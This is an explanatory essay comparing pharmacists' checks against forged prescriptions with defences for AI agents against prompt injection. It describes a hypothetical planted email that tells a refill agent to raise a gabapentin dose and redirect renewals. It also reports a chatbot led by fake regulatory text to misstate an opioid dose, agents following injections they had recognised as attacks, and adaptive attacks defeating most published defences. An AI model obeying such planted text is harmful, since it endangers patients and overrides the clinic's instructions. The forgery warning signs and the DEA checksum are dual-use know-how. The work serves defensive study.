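# How pharmacies and clinics authenticate written instructions, and what AI agents could borrow

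## Who may instruct a pharmacist, and who may instruct an AI agent

A prescription is an order for a medicine that one professional issues and another carries out. The prescriber, a doctor or other professional licensed to order medicines, chooses the drug and the dose. The pharmacist supplies it, often without having met the prescriber. Some prescription drugs are addictive and sell for high prices illegally, so people forge prescriptions, steal blank ones and alter genuine ones. Pharmacists have therefore had to develop ways to tell which paper, phone and electronic orders are authorised.

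Developers of AI agents now face a similar decision. An AI agent is a language model that can take actions through tools, such as sending email, editing records or placing orders. It works from written instructions, but it also reads emails, web pages and files, any of which may contain a sentence that looks like an instruction. Developers have had only a few years to work out which of those sentences an agent should obey, while pharmacists have had much longer to work out which instructions to follow, with criminals trying to deceive them.

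### Which orders a pharmacist may fill

In the United States, the strictest rules apply to controlled substances. The law restricts how these drugs are prescribed and dispensed because people can abuse them. Federal law sorts them into five schedules by accepted medical use, potential for abuse and likelihood of causing dependence. The *Pharmacist's Manual* (2022) from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which enforces federal drug laws, gives examples and limits for each schedule.

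| Schedule | Examples | How a prescription may reach the pharmacy | Refills |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Heroin, LSD | No prescription possible | None |
| II | Oxycodone, morphine, fentanyl, methylphenidate | Signed paper or electronic order; telephone only in an emergency; fax alone only in special cases | None |
| III | Tylenol with codeine, ketamine, anabolic steroids | Paper, electronic, telephone or fax | At most five, within six months |
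| IV | Diazepam, alprazolam, tramadol | Paper, electronic, telephone or fax | At most five, within six months |
| V | Cough preparations with a little codeine | Paper, electronic, telephone or fax | As the prescriber authorizes |

Most everyday medicines, blood-pressure tablets for instance, need a prescription but sit outside the schedules.

The Drug Enforcement Administration's *21 CFR Part 1306*, the federal regulation on prescriptions for controlled substances, requires the prescriber to have authority from the state and to be either registered with the DEA or exempt from registration. The prescription must include the date, the prescriber's signature and registration number (DEA number), the patient's name and address, the drug's name, strength, form and quantity, and the directions for use.

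The law calls a nurse or secretary who acts for a prescriber an "agent". According to the Drug Enforcement Administration, an agent may prepare a prescription for the prescriber to sign, fax a signed one where the rules allow fax, or telephone the pharmacy with a Schedule III, IV or V order that the prescriber has dictated. The agent may not decide that the patient needs the drug, even when the agent is the one who telephones the pharmacy.

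### One prescription by four routes

Take thirty tablets of diazepam, a Schedule IV sedative that may lawfully travel by any of the four routes.

With a paper prescription, the prescriber signs the form and gives it to the patient. Before that, a forger can steal a pad from the clinic, or have pads printed with a real doctor's name and a phone number that an accomplice answers. The Drug Enforcement Administration warns pharmacists of both, and of computer-made prescriptions from doctors who do not exist. A dishonest secretary could also enter a wrong quantity that a busy prescriber signs without noticing. After the form is signed, the patient carries it to the pharmacy unsupervised, and can change the number of tablets or copy the form and use it twice. The pharmacist is the next person with a reason to check for alterations or copies.

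When a prescription is telephoned in, the prescriber or a member of their staff dictates it and the pharmacist promptly writes it down. The patient has no paper prescription to alter, but the pharmacist has no signature to check and may mishear the order. Anyone who knows the vocabulary and a doctor's DEA number can place the call, and some people phone in their own prescriptions and leave their own number for confirmation. Schedule II drugs such as oxycodone can be ordered by telephone only in an emergency. The pharmacist may supply only enough for the emergency, and the prescriber must send a signed prescription within seven days. If none arrives, the pharmacist must notify the DEA.

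With a fax, the clinic sends the pharmacy an image of a signed paper order, so again the patient never touches it. But a forger needs only a sheet that looks right and a way to fax it, and the image can hide correction fluid or a second colour of ink that the original would show. CPhM's *Protecting Patients, Preventing Fraud*, a guide from the pharmacy regulator in the Canadian province of Manitoba, describes a growing number of reports of forgeries sent by fax or phone. It advises pharmacies to watch for a sending number that does not match the clinic. For oxycodone, a fax usually only lets the pharmacy start preparing the order, because the pharmacist must see the signed original before handing over the drug. There are exceptions for hospice patients, residents of long-term care facilities and certain infusions.

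An electronic prescription travels from the prescriber's software through a network to the pharmacy's software. For controlled substances, the prescriber signs inside an approved application, under DEA security rules known as EPCS (electronic prescribing of controlled substances). If any required detail changes in transmission, the order is invalid and the pharmacy may not fill it. An impostor's best chance is to sign as the prescriber, so federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require prescribers to keep sole possession of any physical signing token and to let nobody else use it or their password. Pharmacy employees with access to the records could alter an order after it arrives, so the pharmacy has to restrict who can make changes.

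All four routes end at the counter, where the pharmacist hands the tablets to someone who claims to be the patient or to be collecting for the patient. That claim can also be false. Forgers who steal prescription pads often make up the patient's name and address.

### One task through an AI agent

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system by a loop in which the system receives a goal from a person, breaks it into smaller tasks, uses tools, observes the results and revises its plan until it finishes or meets a stopping condition. People check on the system much less often than it acts.

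Suppose a clinic runs such an agent for prescription renewals, and a nurse asks it to handle a patient's request for more blood-pressure tablets. The clinic or its software supplier has already written a system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every task, which only someone with access to the configuration can change. The nurse's request comes next, and anyone with the nurse's login could send such a request.

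The agent then uses its tools to fetch the patient's email and medical record. Many more people could have written this material, since anyone who knows the clinic's address can send it an email, and a record may include letters from other hospitals or notes that patients typed into a form. Finally, the agent sends a renewal to the pharmacy through the clinic's own account, so the pharmacy receives a genuine message from the clinic no matter who wrote the text that prompted it.

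Inside the agent, these sources lose most of their separateness. A language model takes as input one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words that software has converted to numbers. The software around the model joins everything end to end: system prompt, nurse's request, email, record. From that sequence the model calculates a probability for every possible next token,

P(next token | all the tokens so far),

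then the software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the calculation again. A tool call comes out of the same process. It is a stretch of output in a format that the surrounding software recognizes and executes.

Developers insert markers to show where the system prompt stops and the user's message or a tool's result starts, and they train models to give some of these parts more weight than others. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the extra weight is a tendency learned from examples. Nothing in the calculation itself stops a sentence in an email from influencing the next action just as a sentence in the system prompt would. Developers can't simply cut the email's influence to zero, because the agent has to use what the email contains. A pharmacist who takes an order by phone knows that it came by phone, whatever the caller said, whereas the model has only the markers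 to indicate where text came from.

Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in material that an AI system reads, so that the system treats the text as an instruction. Researchers call the attack indirect when the text sits in a web page or email that the agent fetches, and the attacker then needs no access to the agent. Syed and colleagues attribute the problem to current models, which "do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text". They cite a benchmark by Zhan and colleagues, who ran 1,054 test cases of indirect injection against 30 agents with tools. One agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, followed the planted instruction in roughly a quarter of cases, and more often when the attackers reinforced the wording. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so that rate is no guide to current models, though they share the underlying weakness.

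Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that Mindgard, a security firm, fed fake regulatory updates to the public chatbot of Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah. The chatbot then stated the standard dose of OxyContin, a brand of oxycodone, as 30 milligrams every 12 hours, triple the typical level for most adults. The planted text changed the stated dose even though it was presented as news about regulations rather than as an order. Mindgard did not test the version that Utah uses, and Doctronic's co-founder told Axios that the company excludes controlled substances from all its programs, regardless of what appears in a conversation.

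### Five questions for whoever receives an instruction

A pharmacist with a prescription and an agent with an email have the same five things to establish.

- *Authenticity*: does the instruction come from the person it names? A caller who gives a real doctor's name and DEA number may be somebody else entirely.
- *Integrity*: is it unchanged since its author issued it? A patient can turn 10 tablets into 40 on a prescription that a doctor really signed.
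- *Authorization*: is its author entitled to order this particular action? A nurse who phones in diazepam on her own initiative may give her true name and be perfectly clear, but she has no power to prescribe it.
- *Freshness*: is it still in force, and has nobody used it already? When a patient brings a paper copy of an order that first went electronically to another pharmacy, the pharmacist must ask that pharmacy whether it has dispensed the drug, and void the paper if it has.
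- *Legitimacy*: ought anyone to carry it out, even if it is genuine and authorized? A registered doctor may sign for oxycodone that the patient has no medical reason to take, and a pharmacist who knowingly fills the order breaks the law as well, under a duty called corresponding responsibility.

A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. The doctor's signature on the altered prescription is real, which is why someone would bother to alter it. Provenance, the record of where a text came from and who handled it, helps a great deal with authenticity and integrity, but much less with legitimacy, because the right person can still give a bad order.

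### The refill inbox

Laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, but Utah used a program for waiving such laws to let Doctronic's chatbot handle renewals, according to Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Eleven members of the state's medical licensing board asked for a halt in March 2026. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension and diabetes, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Under its design, doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any prescription goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. Most requests are still not fully automated. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites company data in which the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September.

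Suppose a clinic with no waiver and no chatbot has an AI agent that can read the refill inbox, look up patients' records and send renewals to pharmacies. Under its system prompt, the agent should renew medicines that are due, at the dose on record. A nurse asks it to clear the inbox. One of the forty messages, which appears to come from the clinic's medical director, contains instructions to raise a patient's gabapentin, a drug for nerve pain, from 300 to 800 milligrams three times a day, and to send this and all later renewals to a different pharmacy across town. The agent has the tools to do both. The DEA's signing rules do not apply because the federal schedules do not list gabapentin, although some people misuse it.

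Medical directors do sometimes send such emails, so this one could be genuine. A stranger could also have written it, or someone could have changed the dose in a real message. The director may have written it even though the clinic leaves dose changes to the patient's own doctor. It may be three weeks old, and that doctor may have since decided on something else. Even a genuine, current email within the director's authority could be a mistake, for example if the patient's kidneys are failing and cannot clear the larger dose. The agent cannot avoid these risks by skipping the message, because its job is to read the inbox.

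### Five views and three disputes

People who have to act on written orders disagree about when they should accept one. Some think a trained reader can spot a false instruction from its wording, format and oddities. Others would rely on a medium that is hard to copy or alter, such as the tamper-resistant pads that many prescribers use. A third group favors a callback, in which the recipient contacts the supposed author through a number or channel obtained independently of the message. A stricter view is to accept only electronic instructions with a cryptographic signature, which software checks before anyone acts. And some hold that recipients should be able to limit or refuse even a genuine instruction.

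Three disputes affect which of these pharmacy practices AI agents could borrow. The first is whether better authentication reduces fraud or just moves it to credential takeover, in which a criminal takes control of a real person's login, phone number or signing key, or opens an account in that person's name. Researchers also disagree about whether anyone can separate instructions from the information an agent has to read. The third is whether any of these practices works without laws that require people to follow it and hold them liable if they do not.

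## The view that a trained reader can spot a false instruction

Pharmacy regulators expect pharmacists to read every prescription with some suspicion. Reading is inexpensive, needs no special equipment and works on paper, faxed and electronic orders. It can also reveal mistakes that proof of identity would not, such as a tenfold overdose that a real doctor signed by accident. The DEA's *Pharmacist's Guide to Prescription Fraud* asks pharmacists to know the prescriber, the prescriber's signature and the patient, and to watch constantly for forged or altered orders. Two other regulators revised similar advice in 2026. The Ontario College of Pharmacists' *Forgery* took effect in October, and the current version of the New South Wales Health Professional Councils Authority's *Fraudulent prescriptions* (2024) dates from May.

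Some AI developers also assume that a false instruction looks different from a true one. They train models to discount instructions from the wrong source, or they use a second model to flag suspicious text before the agent reads it.

### Warning signs

Some of the signs are on the document. The DEA lists photocopied forms, two colors of ink, two styles of handwriting, and writing that is too legible for a doctor. Directions written out in full are also suspicious, because doctors traditionally abbreviate them. Ontario's list adds correction fluid, changes of font, spelling mistakes and missing security features such as watermarks. In New South Wales, pharmacists also check whether the barcode is missing or does not scan.

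Several of these signs have become less reliable. The DEA adapted parts of its guide from a Missouri document of 1999, when most prescriptions were handwritten. Clinic software now prints legible, complete directions for everyone. Ontario's list includes both spelling errors and a prescription that "looks too good", so either a careless form or a perfect one can arouse suspicion. Electronic forgeries can be very close copies. PDL, which provides indemnity cover to Australian pharmacists, describes a series of them in New South Wales that shared many features with a real doctor's prescriptions. A few changes to the doctor's contact details, including a Gmail address, revealed the forgeries.

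Other signs are in the content of the order, and spotting them takes medical knowledge more than close visual inspection. The dose or quantity may be unusual, or a patient may return every two weeks for a drug that should last a month. The DEA warns of stimulants and depressants on the same prescription, since people who abuse drugs often ask for both. The Ontario College of Pharmacists suggests asking whether the drug fits the patient's treatment history and whether this patient would plausibly see this specialist. It also mentions controlled drugs prescribed alongside other items the patient may not need yet. In New South Wales, a pharmacist can check SafeScript, the state's monitoring system, which generally has a record of computer-generated prescriptions. But sophisticated forgeries there sometimes carry a valid approval number from the national medicines subsidy scheme, so one correct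 detail is weak evidence that the rest of a prescription is genuine.

Guidance for pharmacists also lists warning signs in how customers act. The DEA's examples include several strangers who turn up at about the same time with similar prescriptions from one doctor. Ontario's include a customer who avoids eye contact, hurries the staff, or wears a brace that doesn't match the supposed injury. The Health Professional Councils Authority adds people who phone ahead to check the stock, or who arrive after hours with an urgent need. PDL includes customers who are too friendly. Honest patients in pain can also be nervous, impatient and late, and the Ontario College of Pharmacists tells its members to stay objective and avoid bias. It also warns them against trusting a familiar face, because a customer may have built up a record at the pharmacy with earlier forgeries.

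PDL advises that the presence or absence of such signs is not enough to determine whether a prescription is forged. All of these bodies use inspection mainly to decide which orders to check further, usually by calling the prescriber.

### The DEA number

One sign is purely arithmetical. A DEA number consists of two letters and seven digits, and the last digit depends on the other six. The pharmacist adds the first, third and fifth digits, then adds the second, fourth and sixth and doubles that sum. The two results together must end in the same digit as the DEA number. For AB1234563,

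(1 + 3 + 5) + 2 × (2 + 4 + 6) = 9 + 24 = 33,

so the last digit must be 3, as it is.

The formula is good at catching accidental errors. It catches 60 of the 63 ways to get exactly one of the seven digits wrong, missing only a change of five in the second, fourth or sixth digit. If someone types 7 instead of 2 in the example, the total becomes 43, which still ends in 3. The formula also catches any swap of two different neighboring digits.

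A forger who makes up seven digits at random will pass the check one time in ten. A forger who knows the public formula will pass every time, because the first six digits determine the seventh. Copying the number from a real prescription is easier still. Passing means only that the number is well formed. The DEA may never have issued it, or someone other than the doctor who holds it may have written the order.

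### What the surveys count

Most research on forged prescriptions counts the ones that pharmacists noticed. In France, pharmacists report them to a network of 13 centers that monitor drug abuse, through a survey called OSIAP. *Gabapentinoid Abuse in France* reports that the network recorded about 11,000 forms between 2010 and 2019, and analyzes those that named gabapentin or its close relative pregabalin. Maryse Lapeyre-Mestre of Toulouse and her colleagues took a similar approach in a European survey in 2014. This research aims to find out which drugs people are abusing, and an incomplete count can serve that purpose. Still, the French network combines the survey with other data because each source has gaps, according to *Early Detection of Prescription Drug Abuse Using Doctor Shopping Monitoring* (Soeiro, Lacroix and colleagues, 2021).

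*Evaluation of Medicine Abuse Trends in Community Pharmacies* (Perelló, Rio-Aige et al., 2021) describes a study that trained pharmacists in Catalonia to recognize signs of drug abuse and gave them a questionnaire to fill in whenever a customer showed at least two. Sixty pharmacies took part from July 2017 to December 2019. In 23.7% of the 548 usable reports, the pharmacist thought a prescription was probably forged. This amounts to about 130 reports, or less than one per pharmacy per year. Some pharmacists realized that a prescription was false only after handing over the drug. None of the suspected forgers was over 65, perhaps because older people seldom forge prescriptions or because pharmacists seldom suspect them.

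In *Pharmacist Experience in Discovering Forged Prescriptions in Pharmacies*, Wati, Oktaviani and colleagues surveyed 152 pharmacists in the Yogyakarta region of Indonesia in late 2019 and found that 85% had come across a forgery. The most common signs were handwriting that did not match the doctor's (60%) and an unreasonable quantity or an added instruction to repeat the supply (59%), followed by missing stamps, registration numbers and signatures. These signs come only from forgeries that pharmacists detected. If a forger got the handwriting, quantity and stamp right, the pharmacist probably filled the order and had nothing to report.

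For this reason none of the surveys can give a detection rate, meaning the share of all forgeries that pharmacists catch. They count only the forgeries that were caught. Catalonia's 130 could be 90% of 144 forgeries or 10% of 1,300. Perelló and colleagues acknowledge that there is no "gold standard" for detecting falsified prescriptions. To find the rate, researchers would have to ask prescribers about a random sample of filled orders, or present pharmacists with fakes they had made themselves.

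Tests with planted orders are rare. For *Compliance of private pharmacies in Uganda with controlled prescription drugs regulations* (2020), Kamba, Mulangwa and colleagues sent researchers posing as customers to 27 pharmacies that stocked pethidine, a strong opioid. Five sold it without a prescription. The next day a different customer brought a prescription that lacked the dose and the prescriber's full name, address and telephone number, and ten sold the drug. The researchers also presented nine wholesale pharmacies with bulk orders in the names of invented pharmacies and clinics, and four filled them.

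An obviously defective prescription doubled the number of pharmacies that sold the drug. It's hard to know how far this applies to trained pharmacists who are trying to catch forgers. The 27 pharmacies came from a wider survey of 101, where two-thirds of the people dispensing were nurses or midwives and only 32% of the pharmacies had a pharmacist present. Some staff may also have noticed the faults and sold the drug anyway.

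The DEA wants pharmacists to know prescribers' signatures. In *Self-identification of electronically scanned signatures (ESS) and digitally constructed signatures (DCS)*, 100 people each judged which of ten electronic signatures were their own and which were imitations. They were right 57.6% of the time, not much better than guessing, and only one person got all ten right. A pharmacist may have an original in ink and older prescriptions to compare it with, which should help. But a pharmacist looking at a scanned signature on a fax has little more to go on than these people had, and is judging someone else's signature.

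### Rare forgeries and false alarms

Even a pharmacist with a high detection rate would raise many false alarms, because most prescriptions are genuine. Nobody knows the true figures, so suppose that one order in 2,000 is forged, and that inspection catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 2% of genuine orders. This is what happens to 200,000 orders:

| | Forged | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
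| Flagged | 90 | 3,998 | 4,088 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 195,902 | 195,912 |
| Total | 100 | 199,900 | 200,000 |

Only 90 of the 4,088 flagged orders, or 2.2%, are forged, so the pharmacist suspects about 44 honest customers for each forgery caught. Catching every forgery would raise the forged share of flagged orders only to 2.4%. For half of the flags to be right, the pharmacist would have to cut false alarms from one in 50 genuine orders to about one in 2,200.

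Inspection is more useful in a riskier group. Suppose one in 20 oxycodone orders that arrive late on a Saturday from an unknown doctor is forged. Out of 1,000 such orders, the same inspection would flag 45 forged ones and 19 genuine ones, so 70% of the flags would be right. This supports New South Wales's decision to aim its advice at high-risk medicines. A false alarm takes some time if it leads to a phone call, but it can harm a patient who needs the drug if it leads to a refusal.

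### Training a model to rank its instructions

An agent can consider where text came from, though it has no customer to look at. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy, a fixed order of priority for the sources of text a model reads. According to *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026), they showed that training a model on examples of this ranking makes it better at resisting instructions from less trusted sources. OpenAI's current order is system, developer, user, tool. Emails and web pages that an agent fetches are tool results, so they have the lowest priority.

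Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also at OpenAI, define the ranking mathematically. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that would satisfy the i-th source, counting from the top. Going down the list,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

In words, the model follows a lower source as far as the higher ones leave room for it, and ignores it where they conflict.

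In the refill inbox, the system prompt limits the agent to the dose on record. The emailed request for 800 milligrams of gabapentin conflicts with that limit, so the agent should ignore the new dose. But the system prompt does not specify a pharmacy. The email's other instruction, to send all later renewals to a pharmacy across town, conflicts with no higher-priority instruction, so the agent could comply under the rule as written. To prevent this, the clinic would have to foresee such an instruction and forbid it.

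A model also has to apply the ranking reliably. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which open models scored roughly half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, to follow the ranking more reliably. A second model repeatedly wrote low-ranking messages to get it to break a high-ranking instruction. A short program checked whether it had, and the training rewarded responses that followed the instruction. The score on OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections rose from 44% to 100%, but on an outside benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, it rose only from 88% to 91%.

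To guard against false alarms, the researchers also included harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted a refusal as a failure. When they left these requests out, the model's average helpfulness score in safety tests fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

Guo and colleagues then paid 127 people to attack the model, with a bounty for success. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% afterwards, even though they made more attempts after the training, about 52 per task on average. Adding a second model to check the answers reduced the rate to 7.1%. This is a real improvement, but a persistent person with no special background could still succeed on roughly one task in fourteen.

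### Injection detectors

A detector is a separate, usually small model that reads each email or web page before the agent does and scores how much it resembles an injection. If the score passes a threshold, the software drops the text or asks a person to look at it. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more injections but raises more false alarms.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen detectors on text that agents receive from their tools. Their false-alarm rates on harmless text ranged from zero to over 90%. One detector, PIGuard, gave its highest possible score to a message that only confirmed a password change. It also flagged 29.5% of harmless results in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. Because an agent reads several results per task, those flags would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks even with no attacker involved.

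Liu then adjusted every detector so that it wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless text. At that setting, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, which had supplied part of its training data, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. A detector from Horizon-Labs, trained on the kind of text that agents read, caught 82.2% in AgentDojo and all of those in a set of simulated customer-service tasks, but only 37.7% in BIPIA. Detectors seem to do well on text that resembles their training data, much as a pharmacist may know the habits of local doctors but not those of a hospital in another state.

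The largest recent test uses injections from real websites. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with about 1.09 million web pages that a browsing agent had read and an automatic screen had marked as possible attacks. Three language models then voted on each page and judged that only 5.3% held a real injection. The researchers built pairs of pages that were identical except for the injection, and asked 16 models to tell which pages contained one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best combined score for misses and false alarms among the general-purpose models, but it still flagged 14% to 15% of the clean pages. A small detector that the researchers trained on such pairs flagged only 1.35% of clean pages when it read the raw page code, and caught about 98% of the injections.

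Those are excellent figures, but most of the detector's flags would still be wrong if injections were as rare as false prescriptions are assumed to be. At one injection in 2,000 pages, only about 3.5% of flags would be right. Someone at the clinic would have to check about 28 flagged pages to find one attack, and might well stop looking carefully.

Chen and colleagues also found that a model that can recognize an injection may still follow it. They gave 15 of the models an ordinary task on each attacked page and, separately, asked them whether the page contained an injection. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the planted instruction, the same model had identified it as an attack in the separate test. Similarly, some of the pharmacists in Catalonia handed over a drug they had doubts about because the customer pressed them. A model asked to classify a page can focus on that question,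 while an agent in the middle of a task has other work to do.

### How many tries the attacker gets

A forger at a pharmacy counter gets few tries, because each one takes a person and a document and may end in arrest. Pharmacists in New South Wales have to notify the police of forgeries, and Ontario's monitoring system can warn pharmacies about a known forgery or a stolen pad. The forger learns little from a refusal, and the next pharmacist may notice something different. Forgers improve their odds by choosing newly opened pharmacies, holidays and late hours, when staff are fewer or less experienced. Kamba and colleagues cite American research on drug dealers who found a few lax pharmacies and sent groups of patients to empty their shelves. This still takes time and exposes people to the police.

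An attacker who wants to fool an AI agent can test false instructions in private and send the clinic only one that worked. Anyone can download many of the detectors that Liu tested and run them at home. To experiment on a closed model, the attacker can open an account.

The number of tries makes a large difference. If an attack succeeds with probability p, and each try is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

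1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Guo and colleagues paid testers to attack the trained model, and about 0.4% of their attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, three would give a 1.2% chance of at least one success, and 500 would give about 87%. Real attempts are not independent. Every attempt may fail on some tasks, while on others an attacker can learn from each failure.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of that learning. Injections taken from real websites succeeded against seven agents on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. The researchers then let an automated attacker revise each failed injection based on the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts. Success rose to 31% against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 79% to 95% against the other five. They did not run this test on the newer GPT-6 Astra, which might do better. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were also harder to push into an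 action than into a wrong answer. When the attacker's goal was to change something, such as a file or a message, success fell to 8% and 29% respectively. Those lower figures are more relevant to a refill agent, which does its damage by sending an order.

Published defenses have fared worse against determined attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defenses. The developers of most of these had reported that attacks almost never worked. The team adapted its attacks to each defense, used plenty of computing power, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One model trained to ignore instructions in outside text let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of the adapted ones. Attacks got past three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time,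 and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

More than 500 people joined a contest that the team ran alongside the automated attacks. On a selection of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. Many of the successful texts read like routine office notes with nothing obviously harmful in them, and a detector strict enough to stop them would also have stopped many real notes. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having because they are easy to add and block some unsophisticated attacks. The medical director's email in the refill inbox would be harder to detect, since a real one could use exactly the same words.

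## The view that the carrier should be hard to copy or alter

Regulators can also require prescription forms that are hard to copy, alter or print, so that a forger leaves traces even a tired pharmacist can find, such as the word VOID across a photocopy. Some AI developers similarly use software that marks each piece of text with its source before the model reads it, so that the model doesn't have to rely on the wording alone.

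### The Medicaid rule

In 2007 the US Congress passed a spending law that set a condition on drug payments under Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. When a prescriber orders an outpatient drug on paper, the federal government pays for it only if the pad is tamper-resistant.

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of Medicaid, set out what such a pad must do. CMS's *Medicaid Tamper-Resistant Prescription Information for State Health Policymakers* (2007) lists three characteristics:

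- it prevents unauthorized copying of a blank or completed form;
- it prevents anyone from erasing or changing what the prescriber wrote;
- it prevents the use of counterfeit forms.

Each state chose which features would satisfy the three characteristics. CMS first planned to require one characteristic from October 2007 and all three from October 2008. The first deadline moved to April 2008, but CMS's 2008 edition of the notice kept the October date for all three. From April to October 2008, a form that resisted photocopying met the requirement even if its ink could be washed off.

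### How the features work

A national focus group recommended features that appear in two North Dakota Health and Human Services publications, *Best Practices for Medicaid Tamper-Resistant Prescriptions* and a set of answers for pharmacists.

| Feature | How it works | Guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden background pattern | VOID, COPY or ILLEGAL appears across a photocopy | Copying |
| Microprint line | Looks like a plain signature line, but is tiny text that a pharmacist can read at five times magnification; a copier blurs it | Copying |
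| Chemically protected paper | Solvents bring out a stain or the word VOID | Alteration |
| Toner-lock paper | A coating holds laser-printed text so that nobody can lift it off | Alteration |
| Bordered quantity | Asterisks on both sides of the number, and the number in words, leave no room for an extra digit | Alteration |
| Heat-sensitive ink | An image fades or changes color when someone rubs it or breathes on it | Copying and counterfeiting |
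| Printed list of features | Shows the pharmacist what to check | Counterfeiting |

Pharmacists see forms from many suppliers and cannot know every design, so they can use the printed list of security features to learn what to check. A counterfeiter can print the list too, but if it mentions heat-sensitive ink, a pharmacist can rub the image and detect a forgery made with ordinary ink.

The features also cause false alarms. When a clinic faxes a form with a hidden background, VOID may appear on the pharmacy's copy of a valid order. The pharmacist then has to phone the prescriber and treat the order as a phone prescription.

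### The exempt routes and plain paper

CMS exempted telephone, fax and electronic orders because they go straight from the prescriber to the pharmacy, without the patient handling them. This reasoning accounts for dishonest patients but not for impostors who phone in orders. In June 2024 the New York State Office of the Medicaid Inspector General warned pharmacies about fraudulent telephone prescriptions for expensive drugs, including Ozempic and the blood thinner Eliquis.

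Many clinics print prescriptions from their software, and CMS changed its mind about whether these prescriptions need special paper. At first it read "pad" in the statute strictly. According to CMS's *Tamper Resistant Prescriptions*, a prescriber could not make ordinary paper comply by using gel ink or writing "thirty" beside "30", because the protection had to be in the paper or already printed on it. CMS also believed nothing a clinic printed on plain paper could resist copying.

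It later accepted that plain paper could. Judging by the examples that North Dakota Health and Human Services publishes, this is probably because software can print a microprint signature line along with the order, and a copier will blur that line on any paper. This works against copying but does less against counterfeits, because a forger with similar software and a good printer can produce a new original without buying special paper.

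### State forms and serial numbers

Some states require more. The California State Board of Pharmacy's *New Laws Regarding Security Prescription Form Requirements and CURES Reporting* (2020) lists 15 elements that prescription forms for controlled substances have needed since January 2021. Only printers approved by the state's Department of Justice may make the forms. One element is a row of six boxes for the quantity, starting with 1–24 and 25–49. A patient who changes 10 tablets to 40 would also have to move the prescriber's tick from the first box to the second, but a patient who changes 30 to 40 would not, because both quantities fall in the second box.

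Each California form also has a serial number and a barcode. The serial number identifies the sheet, not the prescriber (California Department of Justice, Board of Pharmacy and Medical Board, 2019). Prescribers must report lost or stolen forms to the police and to CURES, the state's database of controlled-substance prescriptions, according to the California State Board of Pharmacy's *Controlled Substance Utilization, Review and Evaluation System (CURES) and Controlled Substance Prescriptions*. Pharmacies report the serial number of each form they fill to CURES, under guidelines from the Medical Board of California (2019).

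Serial numbers help establish freshness, meaning whether a prescription has already been used, which the other features mostly don't. Even a flawless-looking photocopy has the original's number, so two fills under one number suggest a copy. The numbers on a stolen pad are also known, so its forms can be identified. However, a pharmacy has one working day after dispensing a drug to report it to the database, so the database may be better at tracing fraud than stopping it.

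The state health department issues New York's prescription forms. Public.law's *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 281* requires serialized forms that are "non-reproducible and non-transferable". They are now mainly a backup, because the state requires electronic prescribing except in cases such as power failures, veterinary prescriptions and temporary waivers. Prescribers must register before ordering pads and renew their registration every two years, and they may mail back leftover forms when they retire, according to New York State Dental Association's *NYSDOH Issues Updated Official Prescription Order Form*. Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* requires hospitals to record which staff have forms and to recover the forms from anyone who leaves.

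This record-keeping covers only orders written on the serial-numbered paper. The New York State Department of Health's *Pharmacy Update* (2009) told pharmacies to enter eight nines as the serial number of a telephoned order for a controlled substance, and eight Zs for an order from another state.

### Whether special paper reduces fraud

Pharmacist's Letter's *new requirement to use tamper-resistant pads for most written Medicaid prescriptions* put the Medicaid rule's expected savings from reduced fraud and abuse at $200 million over five years. No published evaluation appears to have checked whether those savings occurred or whether forgeries became less common.

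The closest evidence comes from France, which in April 2017 began to require secured forms, already compulsory for narcotics, for the sleeping pill zolpidem. Laforgue, Rousselet and colleagues (2022), in *Did the New French Regulation of Zolpidem Decrease the Problematic Consumption*, note that zolpidem was the most common drug on the suspicious prescriptions that French pharmacists reported from 2015 to 2017, and that it fell to fourth place in 2018. They also questioned 243 people at risk of misusing the drug, who reported fewer fraudulent ways of getting it after the change. But forged prescriptions had not been their main fraudulent source of the drug, which they also got on the black market and by visiting several doctors.

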